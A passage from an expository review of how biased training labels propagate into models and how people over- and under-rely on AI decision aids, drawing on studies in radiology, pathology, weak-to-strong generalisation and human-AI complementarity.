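The formula roughly predicts the sharp rise between one half and three quarters. Near the edge of a woman's face, the share of pixels with the wrong label is about the same as the share of shrunken outlines. Once that share exceeds one half, the wrong label is more common than the right one, and the model excludes the pixel however high its true probability. Two training methods designed for random label noise did not help. When all the women's outlines were too small, the gap was about 21 points with either method and with ordinary training.

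An earlier study from the same university, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), used labels whose bias was not simulated. It had two sets of tumour outlines for 1,506 breast cancer patients, one from 16 expert radiologists and one from an existing computer model that did worse on younger women. The gap in Dice score between the age groups with the best and worst results was 0.040 after training on the experts' outlines and 0.066, or 66% larger, after training on the computer model's.

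Label bias accounts for only part of that difference, because younger women had worse results even with the experts' outlines. Their tumours were larger and more varied. For one age group at a time, the researchers also replaced experts' outlines with the computer's, but only where the computer's were already good. They report no meaningful effect on the disparity, which is unsurprising because those outlines were close to the experts'. A machine made the errors in this study, so the study is evidence about how a model learns from biased labels rather than about human judgement.

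In the physics study *U-Net based particle localization in granular experiments* (2026), several people marked the centres of the same particles in photographs. One labeller, whom the paper calls Alice, consistently placed her marks less than a pixel to one side of the group's average, and another, Bob, placed his less than a pixel to the opposite side. A network trained on 13 images labelled by Alice still reproduced her displacement, and one trained on 7 labelled by Bob reproduced his.

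The researchers then retrained a network on the average positions from ten labellers. This reduced the directional bias, but only because the labellers' habits differed. The new network's positions were on average 1.35 pixels from the consensus of eight labellers, compared with 1.38 for Alice's network and 1.44 for Bob's, so individual habits explained little of the total error.

A similar experiment on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis had a less reassuring result. In *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (2019), a less experienced rater tended to mark less tissue as diseased than a more experienced one. The network trained on the less experienced rater's outlines showed the same bias more strongly and more consistently than the rater did, which is known as bias amplification.

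### When a model is better than its labellers

At the first of the two imaginary hospitals, a clerk mislabelled one X-ray in ten at random. A model that can tell which X-rays show fluid would learn to output 0.9 for those and 0.1 for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, it could be right on all 1,000. The second hospital's labels were just as accurate, but a model that learns them perfectly is right on only 900.

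Researchers who study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves are particularly interested in models that surpass their labellers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced the term weak-to-strong generalisation for a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than it. The weaker model stands in for the human supervisor. Their result suggested that imperfect supervision might be enough, but did not settle which imperfections the stronger model would overcome.

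Later theory gives a partial answer, which Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, summarise and extend. A model, called the student, can represent some patterns and not others. It inherits the part of the labeller's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Call the average squared size of the inherited part *I* and of the filtered part *F*, and let *A* be the squared error that the student would make even with perfect labels. In the simplest case that Li and Cai treat,

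labeller's error = *I* + *F*

student's error = *I* + *A*

The student is more accurate than the labeller whenever *F* is larger than *A*. If the labeller's errors are mostly patterns the student can learn, the student filters out few of them and may be less accurate than the labeller.

The radiologists who measured the width of a heart each had an expected squared error of 125 mm², of which 25 came from the bias they shared. Suppose a model learns from one such measurement per X-ray, filters out all the random error and has an *A* of 10. It still has the full 5 mm bias, so its expected squared error is 25 + 10 = 35 mm². That is far lower than any one radiologist's, but slightly higher than the 29 mm² for the average of 25 radiologists' measurements.

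A labeller's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their labels are for training. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the labellers' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest errors form a pattern the student can represent. They also show that a developer cannot always determine which situation applies by collecting more unlabelled examples. In another of their examples, two situations produce identical unlabelled data, yet learning from a particular labeller reduces the squared error by 3 in one and increases it by 1 in the other. The developer needs some cases with correct answers to distinguish them.

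These results are exact for a simplified learner whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. They cover, for example, training only the last layer of a network, but not the full retraining that developers often use. In this theory, a more capable student is not necessarily safer, because being able to represent more patterns reduces its own error *A* but can increase the error it inherits. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that most work on the subject has assumed clean data, whereas the weak teacher and the examples it labels often have systematic biases linked to patients' demographics or to how the images were made.

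### Human-like biases in language models

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, so each next word is in effect a label. The ratings that people later give its answers are also labels. With so many writers, one person's unusual mistakes should mostly cancel out, while errors that many people share should remain. If no other factors mattered, language models would have roughly the biases that people share.

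Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that language models amplify human biases as well as inherit them. In their reading of the research, biases are typically stronger in the models than in the people who produced the training data, and many have grown in newer models. They also think some biases are new. For example, language models prefer text written by language models, and in selection tasks they can develop preferences between invented social groups that have no existing stereotypes.

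The most disturbing example from Marin-Llobet and colleagues concerns dialect. Several widely used models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But they were more likely to give a speaker a low-status job, convict them of a crime or sentence them to death when the same content appeared in African American English rather than Standard American English. Marin-Llobet and colleagues believe that training on human preferences teaches a model to answer direct questions without bias but leaves the underlying association in place.

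The paper is a commentary on existing studies, some of them by its own authors, and has no new data. Its evidence that models have consequential biases is stronger than its evidence that they amplify human ones. As the authors acknowledge, nearly all of this research comes from outsiders without access to the training data. These researchers can show that a model is more biased than a sample of human participants, but they cannot compare it with the text it learned from or easily rule out that a supposedly new bias was already in that text. In the dialect research, models are compared with what people today are willing to say, which may understate how biased people are.

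By contrast, Jev, a recent model from TypeSafe AI, avoided some common human errors in tests. It returns a choice or a score with probabilities instead of writing text, so that other software can act on its answer directly. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 of its responses to classic tests of human bias and to a pricing task. Jev answered nine puzzles with tempting wrong answers correctly every time. It never chose to put more money into a bad project because of what had already been spent. People often choose differently when a question describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. In the original human experiment, this change reduced support for the safe option from 72% to 22%. Jev's choice of the safe option fell from 100% to 97% on that question and did not change on a reworded version.

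Jev also showed little social bias. The researchers asked it what opening price to offer a car buyer, using 125 names associated with White, Black and Hispanic men and women. When the name was the only clue to the buyer's background, the average price differed by less than $11 between any two groups. This is some evidence against hidden bias, but it comes from a single scenario.

Irrelevant details affected Jev. The researchers mentioned the sum of two dice before asking for a shoplifter's sentence. Raising the sum from 3 to 9 lengthened the sentence by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months among human legal professionals. The order of the options could have a much larger effect. In a choice between two safety programmes, Jev picked the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it was listed second, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first.

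Even where Jev's choices stayed the same, its probabilities often changed. Describing outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by about 34 percentage points on the original question and lowered it by about 11 on the reworded one. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically only if Jev's probability is at least 80%. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though Jev's preferred answer was the same.

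Jev did worst on the conjunction rule, the rule that two things cannot be more likely to be true together than either is alone. People often break it when an added detail, such as membership in an activist group, seems to fit a person's character. Jev answered the best-known version of this test correctly in all 500 responses, but got a new version of the same problem wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 further scenarios and 15,000 responses, it was wrong 54% of the time.

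One likely explanation is that the famous problem appears in the training text with its solution, although the researchers caution that their results do not establish this. They tested most of the other biases with only one original question and one adaptation, so Jev's good results on them may be just as fragile. Asking the same question 500 times shows how consistent Jev's answers are, but not how Jev would do on other questions of the same kind.

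The two papers do not directly contradict each other, since Jev is one specialised model and the commentary covers many general-purpose ones. But Jev's results do not fit the claim that language models uniformly exaggerate human biases. Jev shares some of its errors with people, while others are its own. The difference matters to users because they can expose a preference for one position in a list by reversing the options, but when Jev breaks the conjunction rule, it may give the answer they already found convincing.

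## Why errors shared by person and aid are hard to catch

When a radiologist and an aid agree, their answer is much more likely to be right than the radiologist's alone only if the two tend to make mistakes on different cases. Suppose each gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. They therefore agree on 68% of cases and are right on 64/68, or 94%, of those.

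Errors that tend to fall on the same cases are correlated. Write φ for the correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. If each has the error rate *e*, the chance that both are wrong is

*e*² + φ*e*(1 − *e*)

If a radiologist and an aid are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases. If their errors are correlated with φ = 0.6, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6% of cases, more than three times as many, even though neither is less accurate.

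| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 73.6% |
| Only one right | 32% | 12.8% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 13.6% |
| Agreement is right | 94% | 84% |
| Radiologist's errors on which the aid disagrees | 80% | 32% |

A radiologist who rechecks a case only when the aid disagrees would recheck four fifths of their own errors in the first situation and under a third in the second. The aid is 80% accurate in both, so the radiologist can't tell from its accuracy which situation they are in. To estimate φ, someone has to record the person's and the aid's answers on a set of cases with known correct answers.

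In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, where the radiologist and the aid shared 10 errors, the correlation is about 0.49. A value of 0.6 may be high for a person and an AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured 0.41 between people and AI models, and 0.60 between two models.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Economists have observed it in experiments on how people form beliefs and make financial decisions. In diagnosis, it can turn a weak suspicion into near certainty.

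Two papers from a group at MIT and Northwestern University examine when this mistake makes an aid harmful. The earlier is *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), and the later is *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

One example in the earlier paper is a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it, because healthy patients are so numerous that most flags are false alarms. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%.

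Amin and colleagues use these figures to show how strong two modest sources of evidence can be together. But suppose the AI has learned to read the same image the way the doctor does, so it flags exactly the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, and the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the two flags are independent would expect about 83 of every 100 patients with both flags to be ill, when the real number is 6 or 7.

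In general, the benefit of an aid equals the value of the new information it provides minus the harm from mistakes people make in using it. Amin and colleagues prove this for squared error and for the logarithmic penalty used in training. New information never has negative value, because someone who used it perfectly could ignore it. An aid that provides new information therefore does harm only if the harm from people's mistakes in using it exceeds the value of that information.

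### A model of overlapping evidence

To put numbers on this, Kong and colleagues treat evidence as a collection of cues, small independent pieces of information about the right answer. For an X-ray, a cue might be a blurred edge or the position of a shadow. Each cue has a numerical reading that averages μ₁ when the answer is "yes" and μ₀ when it is "no", with variance σ² in both cases. The further apart the averages are compared with the variance, the more informative the cue. The model measures this by

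θ = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / 2σ²

In the model, "yes" and "no" are equally common. A person or an aid adds up the evidence from all their cues to get the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". They answer "yes" if the total is above zero.

- The capabilities τ*H* and τ*A* are θ times the number of cues that the human and the AI each have. Someone with capability τ who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number.
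- The information overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

Suppose θ is 0.1 and a radiologist has 20 cues, so τ*H* = 2 and the radiologist alone is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. The aid has 5 cues, so τ*A* = 0.5 and the aid alone is right 69.1% of the time. The radiologist has 4 of those 5 cues, so λ = 0.8.

The radiologist sees the aid's log-odds, multiplies each party's log-odds by a weight, and adds the results. Two characteristics of the radiologist determine the weights. Awareness, α, is the fraction of the overlap that they recognise, from 0 for complete correlation neglect to 1 for full recognition. Trust, β, scales the weight on the aid's evidence. It is 1 for someone who takes that evidence at face value and less than 1 for someone who discounts it. The weights on the radiologist's own evidence and on the aid's are

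*w*(*H*) = (τ*H* − αλτ*A*) / (τ*H* − α²λ²τ*A*)

*w*(*A*) = βτ*H*(1 − αλ) / (τ*H* − α²λ²τ*A*)

The radiologist's accuracy with the aid is then Φ(*r*), where

*r* = [*w*(*H*)τ*H* + *w*(*A*)τ*A*] / √(2[*w*(*H*)²τ*H* + *w*(*A*)²τ*A* + 2*w*(*H*)*w*(*A*)λτ*A*])

The top line is the strength of the combined evidence and the bottom line is its noise. The last term under the root comes from the overlap. If a shared cue is misleading, it pushes both sets of log-odds in the wrong direction, and adding them doubles the error.

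A radiologist who is fully aware of the overlap and has a trust of 1 gives their own evidence a weight of 0.95 and the aid's a weight of 0.24. This makes *r* about 1.006 and accuracy 84.3%. A radiologist with the same trust who is unaware of the overlap gives both a weight of 1, so *r* = 2.5/√6.6, or 0.973, and accuracy falls to 83.5%, which is lower than the 84.1% they would score without the aid.

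Even the ideal radiologist gains only 0.2 percentage points, because the aid has just one new cue and its log-odds combine that cue with four old ones. If the aid displayed the new cue separately, the radiologist would have 21 distinct cues and an accuracy of 84.7%.

Double counting also lowers accuracy only slightly here, by 0.6 points. With a trust of 1, this radiologist's accuracy could never fall below 82.7%, even if the aid only repeated cues they already had. The effect on confidence is larger. When this radiologist double counts and feels 90% sure, they are right only 84% of the time. The overconfidence could matter more than the change in accuracy, because someone who is too sure of an answer is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

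### When the person, the aid or the two together do best

Consider a person who ignores the overlap completely and has a trust of 1. The aid makes them more accurate than they would be alone if

(τ*H* + τ*A*)² / [τ*H* + (1 + 2λ)τ*A*] > τ*H*

which simplifies to τ*A* > (2λ − 1)τ*H*. If the overlap is under one half, the right-hand side is negative, so any aid helps, however weak. If the overlap is over one half, a weak aid does harm. Kong and colleagues call this range impairment, because the person would do best alone.

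A strong enough aid, on the other hand, does better without the person. With a trust of 1, this happens when

τ*A* > τ*H*[1 + √(1 + 8λ)] / 4λ

Kong and colleagues call this range automation. Between the two limits, the person and the aid achieve complementarity. For a radiologist who is 84.1% accurate alone, the limits for the aid's own accuracy are as follows.

| Overlap | Radiologist alone is best | Radiologist with aid is best | Aid alone is best |
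|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | Below 93.8% | Above 93.8% |
| 0.5 | Never | Below 89.8% | Above 89.8% |
| 0.8 | Below 78.1% | 78.1% to 86.0% | Above 86.0% |
| 1 | Below 84.1% | Never | Above 84.1% |

As overlap grows, the range of aid accuracy in which the two do best together narrows from both ends. At an overlap of 0.8, the aid helps only if it is nearly as accurate as the radiologist, and with slightly more accuracy than that, it does better alone. If one answer is more common than the other, as "healthy" usually is in medicine, the ranges in which the radiologist or the aid should work alone can only get larger.

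Within the impairment range, a more capable aid can make the person less accurate. With an overlap of 0.8, raising the aid's capability from 0.1 to 0.5 increases its own accuracy from 58.8% to 69.1% but lowers the aided radiologist's accuracy from 83.8% to 83.5%. The better aid has more evidence, but the radiologist already has four fifths of it and counts all of it as new. The radiologist's accuracy stops falling at a capability of about 0.46 and returns to its unaided level at 1.2.

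A radiologist who recognised the overlap would always do at least as well with the aid as the better of the two alone, and would do better unless the aid's evidence already included all of theirs. The automation range therefore reflects how people in the model use advice, and does not show that they have nothing to contribute.

Distrust can make up for correlation neglect. Harm is possible only if the overlap λ exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the radiologist's trust in the aid, so a radiologist with a trust of 0.5 is safe up to an overlap of 0.75. In the worked example, someone who ignores the overlap but has a trust of 0.25 makes the same decisions as the ideal radiologist, because the ratio of the two weights is the same. If the overlap were low, the same distrust would waste good advice. Distrust also lowers the capability at which the aid does better alone. Telling people to trust an accurate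 aid more could therefore help where the overlap is low and do harm where it is high.

Overlap need not shrink as AI improves. If a radiologist picks up 20 of the 25 cues in an X-ray and an aid picks up cues from the same 25 at random, the expected overlap is 20/25 = 0.8, whether the aid finds 5 cues or 15. Amin and colleagues note that the overlap can change if the AI gets access to new kinds of data or if doctors start looking at different things. Overlap also depends on how developers train the aid, and both papers recommend training aids on what people miss.

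### What people did in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset of online workers answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer and said how confident they were. They then consulted either OpenAI's GPT-4o or a smaller Meta model, Llama-3.1-8b, assigned at random, and answered again. The full study had 643 workers. The researchers kept only cases where the worker had answered first and the AI recommended a definite option, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

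The AI raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone, which puts GPT-4o in the automation range. Workers using Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers responded to the two models in much the same way, and about 93% of the difference in how much the models helped came from how often each model was right.

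The workers' main mistake was to give the AI too little weight. The researchers estimated trust at 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), which means workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. A second method gave a similar estimate, 0.254.

These estimates probably exaggerate the workers' distrust. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it had answered the same question correctly in up to 50 attempts. The workers never saw that record, so they could not have given it full weight. The results also depend somewhat on how the analysis treats questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong, which made up about 62% of the data. Different treatments gave trust estimates from 0.22 to 0.37.

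More direct evidence comes from the workers' disagreements with GPT-4o, in which they ended up with its answer about 70% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. It followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. For Llama, a similar rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the AI's reasoning and seem to have spotted some of its mistakes.

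It is much less clear how far the workers' evidence overlapped with the AI's. One method, which checked whether the questions people found hard were also hard for the AI, put the overlap at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Across both models, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Another method, which inferred the overlap from the workers' decisions, gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. These estimates are several times higher and reverse the order of the two models. Kong and colleagues prefer the first method because it measures overlap more directly.

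The estimates of awareness differ just as much, at 0.315 and 1. The researchers reject complete correlation neglect, but they can hardly tell from the data whether a worker recognises a third of the overlap or all of it.

The uncertainty makes little difference to accuracy in this dataset, because with a trust of 0.285 the model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds about 0.86, far above any of the estimates. ChatBench is therefore good evidence of under-reliance but a weak test of whether shared evidence misleads people. The questions also have textbook answers, and nobody had trained either AI specifically to copy these workers' judgements. Overlap could be much higher between radiologists and an aid trained on radiologists' reports.

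### Biases that point the same way

The cues in the model are noisy but unbiased, so a person with enough of them would almost always be right. But label bias pushes the person and the aid in the same direction, however much evidence they have.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI aid read the same 1,000 X-rays, and both miss the small pockets of fluid that appear in 100 of them. On the other 900, each makes 100 errors, independently of the other. Both have an overall error rate of 20%. They share the 100 misses and about 11 other errors, so the correlation between their errors is 0.44, close to the figure that Shi and colleagues measured. When the two agree, they are right about 86% of the time, but on X-rays with small pockets of fluid they always agree and are always wrong. A hospital that checked only the overall figures would not find this out.

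A radiologist who knows that the aid learned from readings like their own can avoid becoming more confident when it agrees, but they still have no reason to change their answer. In the rare-disease example, this knowledge would have kept the doctor from treating a false alarm as near certain. It would not help a radiologist see fluid that both they and the aid overlook.

An aid with the opposite bias might help. If a radiologist overestimates heart width by 5 mm on average and the aid underestimates it by 5 mm, the average of their measurements has no bias. In practice, this depends on whether people will use an aid whose results so often differ from their own.

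### Aids that make human-like mistakes

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, compared aids that were equally accurate but wrong on different cases. The tasks were to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, and to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. First, 305 people judged 50 cases in one of these tasks, which showed where people usually go wrong.

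The researchers then built artificial aids by taking the correct answers and changing some of them. Human-like aids were wrong on the cases people most often got wrong, opposite aids on the cases people most often got right, and a third kind on random cases. Some aids were as accurate as a majority vote of people, which was 60% to 76% depending on the task, and others were 84% accurate.

Another 596 people used one of the aids. They answered each question, saw the advice and answered again. For the first 25 questions, they also learned whether they and the aid had been right. They received no such feedback on the other 25 but could earn money for correct answers.

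Participants preferred the human-like aids to the opposite ones. They rated the human-like aids 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable on five-point scales. They also thought the human-like aids were about 6 percentage points more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate.

Participants switched to the aid's answer 43% of the time when a human-like aid contradicted their first answer, and 26% of the time when an opposite aid did. But the human-like aid contradicted them on only about 26% of questions, compared with 57% for the opposite aid, so the opposite aid changed more answers overall (15% of all answers, compared with 11%). Final accuracy was slightly higher with the opposite aid, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

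The human-like aid also misled participants more easily. By the study's estimates, people who had the right answer gave it up for wrong advice about 34% of the time with a human-like aid and 12% of the time with an opposite one. The human-like aid erred on hard questions, where the few people who had answered correctly were probably unsure, while the opposite aid erred on easy questions, where most people could see that it was wrong. But people also accepted correct advice more often from the human-like aid, about 47% of the time compared with 36% for the opposite aid.

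Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that similarity did not help people distinguish good advice from bad. Their estimates suggest that it may have hurt, since people accepted right advice more often than wrong advice by about 13 percentage points with the human-like aid and 23 with the opposite one. Both aids were extreme by design, and a real one would probably fall between them. The participants were members of the public, and specialists may react differently to an odd mistake.

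### Aids with the opposite bias

In those experiments the aids were wrong on different cases. In *Effective but untrustworthy*, Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa varied the direction of the aid's errors instead. They showed 512 people in Japan squares made of dark pink and light yellow tiles. Each square represented an image of a patient's cells, and the patient had a disease if more than half of the square was dark. Participants judged 82 images on their own, then with an AI's advice, and then again without it.

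Most participants overestimated how much of the image was dark, so they diagnosed the disease too readily. The researchers measured this bias by finding each person's cut-off, the percentage of dark tiles at which they switched from "negative" to "positive". The correct cut-off was 50%. Each participant received advice from one of five AIs, with cut-offs ranging from 40% to 60%.

The published analysis focuses on the hardest images, in which 43% to 53% of the tiles were dark. If an image that is exactly half dark counts as negative, the AI's own accuracy on these images follows from its cut-off.

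| AI's cut-off | AI's accuracy on hard images | Participants' accuracy with the AI | Participants' average cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 51.3% | 44.3% |
| 45% | 55% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| 50% (unbiased) | 100% | 75.7% | 48.0% |
| 55% | 73% | 73.8% | 49.4% |
| 60% | 73% | 70.2% | 49.2% |

An AI that shared the participants' bias made it worse. With the most biased of these AIs, accuracy on the hard images fell from about 65% to 51%. The AI moderately biased in the other direction brought participants' cut-offs closer to 50% than the unbiased AI did. The researchers had predicted this with a simple averaging model. If a person estimates 60% when the truth is 50%, and they give the AI equal weight, unbiased advice leaves them at 55%, while an AI estimate of 40% brings them to 50%.

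The results for accuracy are harder to interpret. The unbiased AI still produced the best score, though opposite bias came close. The comparison between the two directions of bias is also uneven, because more of the hard images were below 50% than above it. An AI that called them all negative was therefore right far more often than one that called them all positive, and part of the harm from the AIs that shared the participants' bias came from their being wrong more often. The two AIs with high cut-offs gave identical advice on every hard image, so the difference between 73.8% and 70.2% must come from the easier images those participants saw, or from chance.

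Offsetting a doctor's bias with an aid biased the other way would also be difficult in a clinic. A developer would need to know the direction and size of each doctor's bias, and an aid that corrected one doctor would mislead a doctor with the opposite bias.

Participants put more trust in an AI that shared their bias. Among those whose AI diagnosed the disease too readily, the people with the strongest tendency to do the same gave it the highest trust ratings, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 for the two AIs. When the AI was too reluctant to diagnose the disease, people with that tendency trusted it least.

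Part of the reason may be that people who don't know the correct answers have to judge an aid against their own answers. In the earlier example, the radiologist and the aid are each right 80% of the time. A radiologist who counted every disagreement as the aid's mistake would think it was 68% accurate if their errors were independent, and 87% if they had a correlation of 0.6. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants preferred the human-like aids even after learning the correct answers to 25 questions, although such feedback should correct this impression. A hospital that chose between equally accurate aids by asking its radiologists which one they trusted would therefore tend to pick the one that shares their mistakes.

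## When people follow wrong advice and when they ignore good advice

Experiments have found both over-reliance and under-reliance on decision aids, sometimes in the same participants. People can reject advice from an aid they trust and drift towards the answers of one they distrust. Over-reliance has several causes: people stay close to a number they have seen, save effort by agreeing, overlook problems the aid does not flag, and feel more confident simply because an answer is available.

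### Anchoring on a number

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to end up near it, even if the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. To measure how strongly advice pulls on someone, researchers compare the person's initial estimate *I*, the advice *A* and the final estimate *F*:

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist had ignored the AI and 1 if they had adopted its estimate.

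Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants did so again with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

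The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a regression predicting the experts' final estimates, the coefficient was 0.55 for their own earlier estimates and 0.44 for the AI's (0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it). People usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice.

Giving advice a weight of about one half is reasonable if the advice is sound and independent of one's own judgement. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they moved less.

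Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate can reduce the average error and still overturn a correct decision. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, a pathologist who moves from 20% to 30% wrongly puts the sample above the threshold, and the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation.

Rosbach and colleagues found that in 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert's estimate moved across the 25% threshold to the same side as the AI's. This corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, since those are only some of the 560. But no expert repeated the task without the AI, so some may have changed their minds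 after two weeks regardless of its advice.

These reversals happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but the errors varied so much that, with only 19 cases per condition, the difference could be due to chance. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

### The effort saved by agreeing

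Checking advice takes far more work than accepting it. *Black Box Warning* cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or think hard about the evidence they have. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when advice is harder to check.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem that a person is still working through. In three experiments, participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct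 answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. Its mistakes were therefore ones that people tend to make on their own, like those of an aid that had inherited human errors.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. Those without access to the chatbot answered 45.8% correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

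The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Participants did not answer before consulting it, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer might have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It suggests that access to a wrong chatbot made people miss about three in ten of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right.

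A time limit did not increase reliance on the chatbot in the second experiment, although it should have if people accept advice to save effort. Half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without a limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% and 74.6%). One possible reason this differs from the pathology study is that the experts had the AI's estimate in front of them, whereas consulting a chatbot uses up some of the 30 seconds.

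The third experiment better supports the effort explanation. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers, but people can evidently tell good advice from bad more often than they usually bother to. However, the feedback showed participants that the chatbot was unreliable, and the experiment did not separate the effect of this from that of the money.

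### Borrowed confidence

People also become more confident when they have access to an AI's answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65% without the chatbot and 77% with it, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. The pathology experts' confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when they had the AI.

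Someone who feels sure has less reason to say "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

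In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could ask the AI. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
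|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants who had the AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the third experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

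Payment made participants consult the AI less and answer more accurately when they had access to it, but they still seldom declined. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant in the fifth experiment would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and 39 cents with it.

The fifth experiment showed participants the AI's answer automatically, while the others required them to ask for it. Shaw argues, in Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), that showing people an AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant. However, this difference had almost no effect on at least one measure, participants' willingness to say "I don't know".

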